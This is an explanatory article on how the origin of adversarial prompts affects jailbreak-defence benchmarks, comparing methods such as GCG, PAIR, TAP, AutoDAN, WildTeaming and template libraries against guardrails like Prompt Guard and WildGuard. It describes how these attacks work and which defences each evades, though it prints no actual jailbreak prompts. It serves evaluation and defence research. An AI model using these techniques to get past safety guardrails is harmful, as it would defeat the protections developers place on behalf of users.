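# How the sources of adversarial prompts shape what a benchmark of AI defences measures

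## What a benchmark of defences measures

A large language model (LLM) is a program that responds to text with text. Companies that build chatbots and other products on LLMs limit what those products will do. An adversarial prompt is text written to get past these limits, and a defence is anything a developer adds to stop such prompts. A benchmark of defences consists of adversarial prompts, usually some harmless prompts, and a scoring rule. Researchers run several defences on the same prompts and rank them by score.

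A benchmark's ranking of defences depends on both the defences and the prompts used to test them. People may write these prompts themselves, generate them with a program, or insert requests into ready-made templates, and a different choice can change which defence ranks first. How much this matters depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

### Attacks and defences

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user, meant to get around restrictions on the model's output. Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI maths tutor that has been told never to give the final answer to a homework problem. A pupil who asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer is attempting a jailbreak.

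In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in something the model will process on the user's behalf. The user is often the victim. For example, someone asks an assistant to summarise a restaurant's reviews, and one review contains an instruction for the assistant to recommend the pizzeria next door. This can work because a model receives its instructions and its data as one run of text.

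The meanings of these terms vary somewhat. NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's own instructions compete with the developer's, which overlaps with jailbreaking. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trains detectors on a broader class of "malicious" inputs that includes undisguised harmful requests and attempts to extract hidden system information. Two detectors of "attacks" may therefore have been built to detect rather different kinds of input.

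Defences act at different points. An input classifier checks the prompt before it reaches the model and blocks anything that looks like an attack, while an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes defences of this type for Claude, Anthropic's model. Safety training changes the model itself so that it refuses certain requests without outside help. Other defences change the prompt. The developer can wrap the user's text in tags, add an instruction to treat it with care, or have it paraphrased first. SmoothLLM, a defence that NIST describes, makes several copies of the prompt, alters each at random, runs the model on all of them and aggregates the answers. The alterations are meant to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. This method requires several model calls for every question and may make the answers worse.

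*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) groups detection, perturbation and protective system prompts together as prompt-level defences, because they work from outside the model and a developer can attach them to any model. A test of such a defence therefore usually measures the defence in combination with a particular model.

### One test item from start to finish

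A test item begins with a seed goal, which is a plain harmful request, such as one for help building a phishing website. An attack source (a person, a program or a template library) turns the seed goal into an adversarial prompt by rewriting it or adding text around it. The prompt then goes to the defence. If an input classifier blocks it, the user gets a stock refusal and the item ends. Otherwise the model responds, though it may still refuse. An output classifier, if there is one, then checks the response. Finally, a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether the response fulfilled the seed goal.

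Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *SoK* for guardrails, their term for defences outside the model. An attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the judge finds that the response meets the harmful goal. The judge compares the response with the goal, so a model that replies to the disguised phishing request with vague remarks about web design has not been jailbroken, even though it did not refuse. In their experiments, GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5 as the judge, and only a 5 counted as a success. Counting 4s as well would have produced an equal or higher success rate from the same responses.

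The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of seed goals or prompts that the judge counts as having got past the defence, under a stated counting rule. The detection rate is the share of adversarial prompts that a detector flags. The ASR can be low even when the detector misses most attacks. One of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested was a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Averaged over nine attack methods, the filter let through 95.8% of the attacks, a detection rate of about 4%, yet the ASR with the filter in place was only 23.9%. The model behind the filter, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had an ASR of 23.7% with no guardrail, so the filter does not explain the low ASR.

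### Why a detection rate needs a false-positive rate

A detector that flags every prompt has a detection rate of 100%, but nobody would deploy it because its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless prompts it flags, is also 100%.

Less extreme cases are easier to get wrong. A service might receive 100,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks. Detector A, with a detection rate of 95% and an FPR of 10%, would catch 95 attacks and block 9,990 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of the prompts it blocked would be attacks. Detector B, with a detection rate of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%, would catch 80 attacks and block about 100 harmless prompts. A leaderboard that shows only detection rates would put A 15 percentage points ahead of B.

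A and B might even be the same detector set to different thresholds. Most detectors score each prompt and flag it as an attack if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Fomin therefore sets the main detectors to the same false positive rate on harmless prompts before comparing how many attacks they catch.

The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on the choice of prompts. For harmless prompts, Wang and colleagues used 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench that look toxic but are benign. A detector that reacts to alarming words could wrongly flag few of the AlpacaEval instructions but many of the OR-Bench prompts.

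Defences against prompt injection can also make a model's output worse in a way that may not show up in either rate. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SecFid* that a model can avoid executing an injected instruction either by processing the text as data or by suppressing it. If a user asks for a translation of an email that contains an injected instruction, a faithful translation renders that instruction along with the rest of the text. A defence that deletes the instruction gets the same security score but gives the user an incomplete translation.

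### A success rate as an estimate

An attack success rate (ASR) describes what happened in one experiment, but people want to conclude more from it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are indisputable as a description of those patients. The claim that the new treatment is better extends to patients outside the trial, and assumes that three-year survival is the right outcome to measure. Similarly, people tend to generalise from ASRs and assume that they measure the right thing, usually without saying so.

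Their proposal is to treat an ASR as an estimate of a population quantity, which statisticians call an estimand, and to say exactly what that quantity is. A probabilistic threat model does this. It has three components:

- success criteria *s*, which define what kind of response to a given request would really count as undesirable behaviour;
- a goal distribution 𝒟, which gives the probability of each harmful request;
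- conditions 𝒞, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, and the method of attack.

Write *P* for a seed goal, τ(*P*) for the adversarial prompt made from it, and *L* for the system under test, defence included. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(τ(*P*)); *P*) = 1 ], with *P* drawn from 𝒟.

Experimenters estimate α by running the attack on a finite list of seed goals, used in place of 𝒟, and scoring the results with a judge *J*, used in place of *s*. The ASR is the fraction of the list on which *J* returns a 1. It may be a poor estimate of α, and a larger sample fixes only some of the possible causes.

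Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates (ASRs), and hold that the two together are sufficient. One is conceptual coherence, which requires that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing. Papers on jailbreaking fail this requirement when they compare a rate that allows hundreds of attempts per goal with a rate that allows one, much as a drug study would if it compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

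Measurement validity requires each ASR to measure its estimand. It fails if a judge makes more mistakes on one system's responses than on another's, or if the list of goals is bad. In a large evaluation of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues used 160 questions meant to violate the usage policies of AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten questions on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one whose answer would clearly violate it, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly fine. One of the adult-content questions asked for tips on using dating apps. With no attack applied, the reported success rates on the 160 questions ran from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and some of those successes must be models simply answering acceptable questions.

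Running the same test on both systems does not guarantee validity either. If developers have trained one system on the benchmark's text, the test no longer measures the same thing in both.

### What "stronger" leaves out

Suppose two defences, A and B, are applied to the same model. A is stronger than B if α is smaller under A. But α is defined only for a given threat model, and changing the attacker's goals or methods can change α by different amounts under the two defences. Together, the goals and methods determine the attack distribution, which is the probability of each kind of adversarial prompt. A claim that A is stronger than B is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the attack distribution.

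The results of Wang and colleagues contain a clear case. Prompt Guard and WildGuard are both classifiers that can screen prompts. On 1,000 prompts sampled from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild, Prompt Guard let through none and WildGuard 3.3%. On prompts from TAP, a program that uses one language model to write attacks on another, Prompt Guard let through 94% and WildGuard 6%. Which is the better detector? On the first set, narrowly, Prompt Guard; on the second, WildGuard by a very wide margin. (These are pass rates only, and a full comparison would also need the false-positive rates.)

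The weighting of attack methods does not affect the order of two defences, however, if one does better against every method. When both screened inputs, GuardReasoner, another guardrail in the study, let through a smaller share of prompts than Llama Guard for each of the nine attack methods, so it would rank higher under any weighting of them. This result covers only those nine methods, run as Wang and colleagues ran them, and a tenth could come out differently.

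### Expected traffic, unfamiliar attacks, determined attackers

The right attack distribution depends on what the reader wants to know, and a benchmark score might support at least three different conclusions.

One is a claim about how well the defence will do on the prompts a deployed system receives, in the proportions it receives them. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that if the goal distribution comes from actual user interactions, a higher attack success rate for one kind of harm than another means that the system misbehaves more often on the first in typical use. The difference has no such meaning if a dataset's developers put the list of goals together by rough heuristics. Traffic is also the natural place to measure how much a defence interferes with ordinary use. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations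 sampled from Claude.ai, which would be about 19 conversations. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives a refusal rate of 0.05% for a month of production traffic. These figures are useful, but they don't measure how well a defence stops attacks, since a classifier that blocked nothing would score zero.

A claim about unfamiliar attacks is harder to support, because the test prompts must differ from anything the developers used to build the defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* used a held-out set that included entirely novel jailbreaks. Fomin trains a detector on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out. The scores are markedly lower than in the usual test, which uses new samples from the same datasets used in training. Tests on unfamiliar prompts give a buyer a better idea of how a defence will handle next year's attacks. But the prompts still come from someone's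 collection, and they were fixed before the defence was tested on them. Fomin says explicitly that this method measures a static shift in the data and does not cover worst-case attackers, which Fomin leaves to other methods.

A determined attacker searches for prompts instead of drawing them from a distribution. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who looks for whichever prompt makes a harmful response most likely. Resistance to such an attacker depends on the maximum of that likelihood over all possible prompts, which can be very far from an average over a stored list. A defence that stops 99% of a benchmark may fail every time on the remaining 1%, and an attacker who can revise a prompt after each refusal has a fair chance of finding one that works. *Constitutional Classifiers++* therefore reports its attack tests separately from its traffic figures. The testers found no universal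 jailbreak (a single method that works across many requests) that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

That is evidence about those testers and the effort they put in. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find, and that the results may change when someone develops a new attack. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, regardless of how the prompts were sampled, but a low success rate on a fixed set of prompts, however large, cannot prove that there is no weakness.

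## Where adversarial prompts come from and what each source leaves in them

A benchmark's attack distribution depends largely on how its prompts are produced. Prompts from one source tend to share features such as length, fluency, stock phrases and number of turns. A detector can learn to use these features even when they have nothing to do with harm.

The topic of an adversarial prompt usually comes from its seed goal rather than from the attack. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary as a guide to write harmful goals by hand. Of the 100 goals in *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took 18 from an older set called AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a related competition, and wrote the other 55 themselves. Any attack program that runs on these lists will produce prompts on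 these topics. When someone writes an adversarial prompt from scratch, they choose both the topic and the wording, so it is hard to tell afterwards which got the prompt past a defence.

### Hired red-teamers and ordinary users

Until January 2025 the data company Scale AI ran a leaderboard on 1,000 human-written prompts. Ten full-time red-teamers (people whose job is to attack a system and find its weaknesses) wrote them, according to Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*. They wrote 91.5% of the prompts without a particular model in mind, so no success score guided the writing of those. A colleague who had seen no model responses then removed duplicates and weak prompts. Prompts averaged 290 characters with a standard deviation of 418, which means many were short and a few were very long. Direct requests were short, and prompts that set up a fictional scene were longer. The writers also used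 slang, memes and indirect cultural references.

The ten came from fields as far apart as chemistry and music education. But they worked in one office, developed methods together and trained mostly on the same three models, so their prompts are probably less varied than their backgrounds.

For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a later Scale AI benchmark on national security and public safety, experienced red-teamers first probed several leading models and then wrote prompts using what they had learned, between 24 March and 18 April 2025. A second expert reviewed each prompt. This is a search with feedback, much like the automated ones below, except that a person does the revising. It is slow, since finding a single weakness by hand can take hours. The public set has 180 prompts on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, 132 on political violence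 and terrorism, and 188 on crime. It leaves out offensive hacking, partly because the team found it hard to set an objective threshold of risk. The related *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) has 1,235 adversarial tasks and varies the language (English or Korean) and the national setting.

Ordinary users write jailbreaks too, and researchers can collect them from chat logs at almost no cost per prompt. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) drew on two public collections of logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It used GPT-4 to label the tactics in about 16,850 prompts, meaning recognisable devices such as a fictional scenario or an assigned personality, and found an average of 6.26 per prompt. The prompts came only from conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged, and each had drawn a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. The high tactic count therefore describes jailbreaks that had already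 worked on at least one model, rather than typical user prompts.

Almost all of this material is single-turn. WildTeaming used only single-turn conversations, FORTRESS consists of single-turn prompts, and Scale AI chose single turns for simplicity even though its red-teamers had experience with longer attacks.

### Token-level optimisers

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the best-known program that searches directly over tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. It needs a seed goal, access to a model's weights and a target string *t*, which is the opening of a compliant answer. GCG appends a suffix to the goal and then changes the suffix token by token to reduce

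L(*x*) = −log *f*(*t* | *x*),

where *x* is the whole prompt and *f*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the model begins its answer with *t*. The model's gradients suggest which substitutions might help, and the program keeps those that do.

Nothing in this formula rewards readable text, and the suffix usually comes out as gibberish. The standard way to measure this is perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

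PPL = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 9 means that the scoring model was on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, successful GCG prompts had average perplexities between about 2,270 and 4,270, depending on the attacked model. Prompts from PAIR, which uses a language model to write its attacks, stayed below 10.

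A second regularity in GCG prompts, which gets less attention, is that they contain the seed goal word for word, so the harmful request is still stated plainly for a classifier to detect. A variant of GCG that optimises one suffix for many goals adds a third regularity, the identical ending of all its prompts.

GCG requires a lot of computation. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes per prompt on an A100 graphics processor, for a model with 7 billion parameters. Chao and colleagues counted 256,000 queries and 17 million tokens with the default settings of 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. GCG also needs the source model's weights, so it can only generate prompts on open models. To attack GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chao and colleagues reused suffixes that GCG had found on Vicuna, an open model.

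### Attacker models that rewrite the request

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses a second language model to write the prompts. This attacker model is given the seed goal and instructions, writes a prompt, receives the target's response and tries again. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) arranges the attempts as a tree, so that one prompt can have several revisions. Both programs work without the target's weights and need comparatively few queries. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR as 30 parallel conversations of at most three rounds, and it used 34 queries on average against Vicuna. Against Llama 2 it used 88 of a possible 90 and never succeeded.

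PAIR and TAP produce fluent prose that rewords the request. The attacker and target may exchange several messages, but the stored prompt is normally only the last version, a single turn. These prompts contain fewer tactics than those from the chat logs, about 4.6 each for PAIR and 4.7 for TAP, and they reuse the same ones. *WildTeaming at Scale* identified 162 distinct tactics in 400 PAIR prompts, 510 in a collection of 666 human-written jailbreaks in the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) style, and 5,688 in the chat logs. But the chat-log sample had over forty times as many prompts as the PAIR sample, and larger samples turn up more distinct tactics whatever their source.

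Some of the repetition comes from the instructions. PAIR's instructions to the attacker name one tactic, which then recurs in the prompts. The effect is clearest in *SSP-Bench* (2026), whose generator works from existing attack collections and reports of real AI incidents. Its instructions require each prompt to be one to three sentences long, under 500 characters and directly phrased, with no role-play. They therefore rule out prompts of 1,000 to 1,999 characters, the length Scale AI's red-teamers found most effective.

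"PAIR" also names a procedure and not a fixed source, so three benchmarks can all report results "on PAIR" and have used rather different prompts. Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models in the original implementations with Mixtral 8x7B to save money, and accept that this may have weakened the attacks. For their benchmark PandaBench, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B to generate prompts for their attack algorithms. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the attacker revises its prompts based on a check for stock refusal phrases, so the revisions favour prompts that avoid a refusal and not directly those that obtain a harmful answer.

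### Evolutionary search

AutoDAN starts from jailbreak prompts that people have written. It makes variations, keeps those that best elicit the harmful behaviour, and repeats the process with them. The resulting prompts read much more naturally than GCG's, with perplexities of about 13, but they stay close to the originals. Their similarity can be measured with embeddings, a language model's numerical representations of texts, where a score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Successful AutoDAN prompts had an average similarity of 0.95 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for PAIR.

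*WildTeaming at Scale* has a measure that makes the consequence plain. Let ASR@*i* be the share of seed goals for which a method finds *i* clearly different successful prompts within 30 attempts. The score is the average over one to five such prompts:

(ASR@1 + ASR@2 + ASR@3 + ASR@4 + ASR@5) / 5.

A method that always finds one success but never a second, different one scores 100/5 = 20. AutoDAN scored between 19.4 and 20.0 on the four models it was tested on, while PAIR scored around 60 on the same models. A hundred AutoDAN prompts may therefore be closer to one jailbreak with a hundred requests inserted than to a hundred different jailbreaks.

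### Template libraries and toolkits

A template library applies the same wording to any request, so making another prompt takes almost no work. Nobody optimises the template for the goal, but people have usually already selected it by passing on the ones that worked. JailbreakBench uses the most popular template from the website Jailbreak Chat for all 100 of its goals. The HarmBench "human jailbreaks" are also a fixed set of in-the-wild templates, so the label does not mean that a person wrote a prompt for each goal.

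A popular prompt may stop working because developers patch it. The Jailbreak Chat template worked for 90% of goals on Vicuna but for none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it. Yet the same template came second among the attack methods in PandaBench, with an average success rate of 15% across a much larger group of models.

Toolkits such as garak and PyRIT run attacks in bulk, and readers can learn little about the source of an attack from the name of the toolkit that ran it. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) built the experiments in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* on PyRIT because it speeds up calls to language models, but they used their own attacks. PandaGuard, the toolkit behind PandaBench, has 19 attack methods, from fixed templates to GCG, and users select among them in a configuration file. A report of a scan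 therefore needs to list the attacks that ran and their settings.

### Human tactics, recombined by program

WildTeaming is a hybrid whose first step extracts tactics from the chat logs described above. The researchers read roughly 200 prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then labelled the remaining prompts, adding new tactics as it found them. This gave 105,438 items, many of them near-duplicates. Grouping them by the similarity of their definitions left 5,688 clusters.

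The second step draws several tactics at random and asks a language model to rewrite a seed goal with them. Two filters remove rewrites that drift off topic or lose their harmful content. On the HarmBench goals, WildTeaming succeeded about as often as PAIR (93.1% against 94.3% on Vicuna, 79.9% against 78.6% on GPT-4). Its successful attacks were more varied, scoring 88.1 on Vicuna against PAIR's 59.5 on the five-prompt score above.

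WildJailbreak is the dataset that the researchers made this way. People often cite it by its total of 262,000 prompts with responses, but fewer than a third of those are attacks:

- 50,050 plain harmful requests;
- 50,050 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones;
- 82,728 adversarial prompts, made from the harmful requests with two to seven tactics each;
- 78,706 harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks.

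A separate test set has 2,000 adversarial prompts and 250 harmless ones in the same style. Without harmless look-alikes, a model could learn to refuse anything with an elaborate framing. A model trained only on the harmful half of the training data refused 54.4% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while one trained on all four parts refused 1.6%.

Only the tactics in this dataset come from human users. GPT-4 invented the seed goals, and Mixtral and GPT-4 wrote the final prompts.

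### Learning which combinations to try

Zymet and colleagues use WildTeaming's queries and tactics but replace its random sampling. They describe the pool as 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 tactics, all mined from the internet. But 50,500 is probably a typo for 50,050, and *WildTeaming at Scale* states that the queries are synthetic. With one query and two tactics per attack, the pool allows more than 8 trillion combinations.

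Their method, Adaptive Instruction Composition, runs 10,000 trials. In each, the program draws 500 random combinations, and a small neural network predicts how well each would do. Each prediction is a normal distribution whose variance measures the network's uncertainty about that kind of combination. The program draws one value from each distribution and picks the combination with the highest value, so it often picks promising combinations and occasionally tries unfamiliar ones. An attacker model then writes the prompt, the target responds, a judge scores the response and the program updates the network. Raising a setting called λ increases the variance, which makes the program explore more and return less to what has worked.

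The table gives the number of successes in 10,000 trials, with the number of different seed goals among them in brackets.

| Target model | Random combination | Learning, more exploration | Learning, less exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,521 (2,408) | 3,626 (3,021) | 5,673 (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 876 (864) | 1,552 (1,321) | 4,500 (1,052) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,830 (1,763) | 2,465 (2,240) | 5,579 (1,900) |

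Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that learning more than doubled the success rate, but that holds only for the less exploratory setting. With more exploration, the gain was between 35% and 77%. On Llama-3-70B, the less exploratory setting had five times as many successes as random combination but covered only about a fifth more seed goals, because it kept trying new tactics on requests it had found the model handled badly. A benchmark made from these successes would have a high success rate and a narrow range of topics.

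The size of the effect may be overstated because the network learned from Llama Guard 2, the same judge that scored these trials. Part of the gain could therefore come from combinations that Llama Guard 2 tends to misjudge. Mazeika and colleagues forbid this kind of overlap in HarmBench. Zymet and colleagues ran a second test on HarmBench with its own judge, and succeeded on every goal against Mistral-7B and on 93.4% against Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts per goal, but they reported no result for random combination in that comparison. The random baseline in the main experiment also lacked one of WildTeaming's two filters, which used a classifier that WildTeaming's developers had trained in-house. Learning very likely helps, since even a network trained on Mistral-7B beat random combination on Llama-3-70B (25.4% against 8.8%), but how much it would help under an independent judge is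 unknown.

Each run of 10,000 trials took between 70 and 120 GPU-hours. The elapsed time was about the same as for random combination, because nearly all of it was spent running the language models.

### What six benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | Attack source | Size | Source models | Are the prompts fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18 methods, mostly programs | 510 seed goals (400 text, 110 with images) | Usually the model under test; for transfer attacks, Llama 2 and Vicuna models or GPT-4 | Goals fixed; most methods write new prompts for each model |
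| JailbreakBench | GCG, PAIR, one template, and random search with a template | 100 seed goals | Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Stored prompts fixed; researchers can submit more |
| WildJailbreak | Human tactics, rewritten by Mixtral and GPT-4 | 82,728 adversarial prompts for training, 2,000 for testing | No single target; a Tulu 2 model filtered the mined prompts | Yes |
| PandaBench | 19 attack methods | 49 models tested | Llama-3.1-8B generates the prompts | Programs and configurations are public |
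| FORTRESS | Expert red-teamers | 500 public prompts, over 1,010 in all | About a fifth each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others | Yes |
| Scale AI's retired set | Ten red-teamers | 1,000 prompts | None for 91.5% of prompts | Yes |

The sizes in the column are not comparable because HarmBench and JailbreakBench count seed goals, each of which yields at least one prompt per attack method, while FORTRESS and the retired Scale AI set count finished prompts.

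Several builders publish a breakdown of their prompts, but they break them down in different ways. JailbreakBench lists the origins of its goals, and WildJailbreak gives the sizes of its four parts. For FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues give the number of prompts per topic and the rough split by developer. Scale AI's *Fortress* explains that about half of the prompts are private to keep them out of training data. Outsiders therefore cannot check what that half contains.

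HarmBench does not report shares by type of source, but its list of methods allows a count. Of the 16 methods for text, seven optimise a suffix token by token, three of them versions of GCG. In six, a language model writes or rewrites the prompt. The remaining three are AutoDAN, the human templates and the unaltered seed goals. An average over methods would give token-level optimisers 44% of the weight, regardless of how often attackers use them. Mazeika and colleagues left out methods that needed a newly trained attacker for each goal, because of the cost, and another method because its full code was not available.

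Later evaluations often combine such sets. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses 250 WildJailbreak prompts, the 500 from FORTRESS, and prompts from an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fixed suite of known prompts and notes that its scores are probably optimistic because no attacker adapts to the responses.

### Why "automatically generated" is not one category

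The figures so far already separate the programs from one another. *WildTeaming at Scale* measured four of them on Mistral-7B with the same seed goals:

| Attack generator | Perplexity | Similarity among successful prompts | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 8.6 | 0.53 | 52 |
| PAIR | 9.6 | 0.54 | 30 |
| AutoDAN | 13.2 | 0.95 | 40 |
| GCG | 2,267 | not measured | not measured |

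Three of the generators produce prompts with similar perplexity, and GCG's is far from theirs. AutoDAN is the outlier in similarity. It also uses more tactics than PAIR, presumably because it inherits long human-written prompts that contain many of them. A benchmark that describes its attacks as "automatically generated" could have any of these profiles.

GCG and PAIR very likely differ more from each other in fluency than either does from human writing, since PAIR writes ordinary prose. But the comparison has no perplexity figure for human-written jailbreaks, so this hasn't been measured. Tactic counts allow a direct comparison, at least for PAIR, which averaged 4.64 tactics per prompt. Users in the LMSYS logs averaged 5.49 and those in WildChat 6.93. On this measure, the two groups of users differ more from each other (by 1.44) than PAIR does from the LMSYS users (by 0.85), so human-written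 prompts, like machine-generated ones, aren't a single category.

Embedding scores from different papers cannot show how much prompts from different sources differ. The average similarity of WildTeaming's successful prompts is about 0.53 in *WildTeaming at Scale* and about 0.27 in the experiments of Zymet and colleagues. The two teams used different seed goals and settings, and the scores also depend on the embedding model. A proper test would give the same seed goals to people and to several generators, embed all the prompts with one model, and compare the distances between sources with the distances within each.

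## Why a defence can be strong against one source and weak against another

Most defences look for a feature that attack prompts share and ordinary prompts lack. If that feature is particular to one source of attacks, the defence will stop prompts from that source but miss equally harmful ones from elsewhere.

The per-attack results of Wang and colleagues show how large the differences can be. Among their nine attacks, LLM-Fuzzer uses GPT-3.5 to vary human-written jailbreak templates. DrAttack splits a harmful request into parts that look less suspicious. The MultiJail prompts are harmful requests in Bengali. ActorAttack and X-Teaming spread an attack over several turns. The ActorAttack prompts are fixed, but in X-Teaming several language models plan a conversation and revise it as the target responds. SelfDefend, one of the guardrails, uses a second language model to work out the intention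 behind a prompt before judging it.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent on Vicuna-13B. This model has weak safety training, so stopping an attack depends mostly on the guardrail.

| Attack | No guardrail | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Prompt Guard | SelfDefend | WildGuard on input | WildGuard on output | GuardReasoner on input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakHub (manual) | 47 | 47 | 40 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
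| GCG (optimisation) | 89 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| AutoDAN (optimisation) | 66 | 66 | 52 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| TAP (generation) | 53 | 83 | 84 | 57 | 14 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| LLM-Fuzzer (generation) | 82 | 87 | 51 | 2 | 21 | 1 | 41 | 4 |
| DrAttack (implicit) | 78 | 78 | 41 | 77 | 1 | 33 | 9 | 15 |
| MultiJail (implicit) | 25 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 13 | 19 | 19 | 6 |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 24 | 24 | 88 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 17 | 14 |
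| X-Teaming (multi-turn) | 96 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 92 | 93 | 94 |

For several pairs of guardrails, which one does better depends on the source of the prompts. Prompt Guard does better than SelfDefend on JailbreakHub, GCG and LLM-Fuzzer, but far worse on TAP (57% against 14%) and DrAttack (77% against 1%). The perplexity filter narrowly beats SelfDefend on GCG but does nothing against DrAttack.

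Switching WildGuard from screening inputs to screening outputs reverses which attack it handles better. DrAttack's success rate falls from 33% to 9%, while LLM-Fuzzer's rises from 1% to 41%. With GuardReasoner, the same switch lowers DrAttack's rate from 15% to 4% and raises LLM-Fuzzer's from 4% to 48%. DrAttack disguises the request, but a harmful answer is still visible to an output classifier. LLM-Fuzzer's prompt template is apparently easier to recognise than the harm in the response.

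Small differences in this table mean little, because most rows are based on 100 seed goals and some of the variation has nothing to do with the guardrails. TAP succeeded 53% of the time with no guardrail and 83% with the perplexity filter, although the filter blocked none of TAP's prompts. TAP writes new prompts on every run, which may explain part of the difference.

### Filters for improbable text

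A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold, so it is well suited to GCG's gibberish suffixes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites Alon and Kamfonas's 2023 finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

Alon and Kamfonas also found that a perplexity threshold alone could flag many harmless prompts, as the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) notes. So they added a small classifier that uses the prompt's length and perplexity. Some harmless text is improbable too, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely causes of false positives.

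Wang and colleagues set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench. With Vicuna as the target, the filter let through 4% of GCG prompts and every prompt from the other eight attacks. With Llama-3-8B as the target, it let through 62% of GCG prompts. GCG had optimised its suffixes separately for each model, so how easily a filter detects an attack's prompts can depend on the target model, even when the attack and the filter stay the same.

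A second large comparison found the same pattern. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 attacks against eight defences, using the 160 questions that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, and averaged the success rates over up to nine models. A perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% but left those of AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP unchanged. For an attack that translates requests into Zulu, the rate fell from 30% to 4%. A model that has seen little Zulu assigns it a low probability, so the filter would presumably block harmless questions in Zulu as well. In the other study, all the Bengali prompts passed, so the filter's effect on a language must depend on the scoring model and the threshold.

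The same difference appears in prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a perplexity threshold works extremely well against Beam Search, an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against Actor Critic, whose prompts are readable.

In the newest and harshest test, Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their perplexity filter, tested at five thresholds, flagged none of the 3,000 records. But they were studying "semantic" jailbreaks, which they define partly by a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, so the filter was unlikely to catch them. The result confirms that such jailbreaks are easy to find in public, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers use them.

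### Random changes to the prompt

SmoothLLM takes a majority vote over the model's responses to randomly altered copies of a prompt, and it relies on the alterations breaking the attack. A few wrong characters can disable an optimised suffix, but a request in ordinary prose still makes sense with typos.

The mathematics shows how much depends on the source. Let α be the probability that the random changes disable the attack in any one copy. If the copies are independent, the probability that the defence succeeds is

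Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99% of the time. With α = 0.3 it succeeds only 15% of the time, and doubling the number of copies to 20 reduces this to about 5%. The vote amplifies whatever happens to the typical copy, so extra computation helps against fragile attacks and hurts against sturdy ones.

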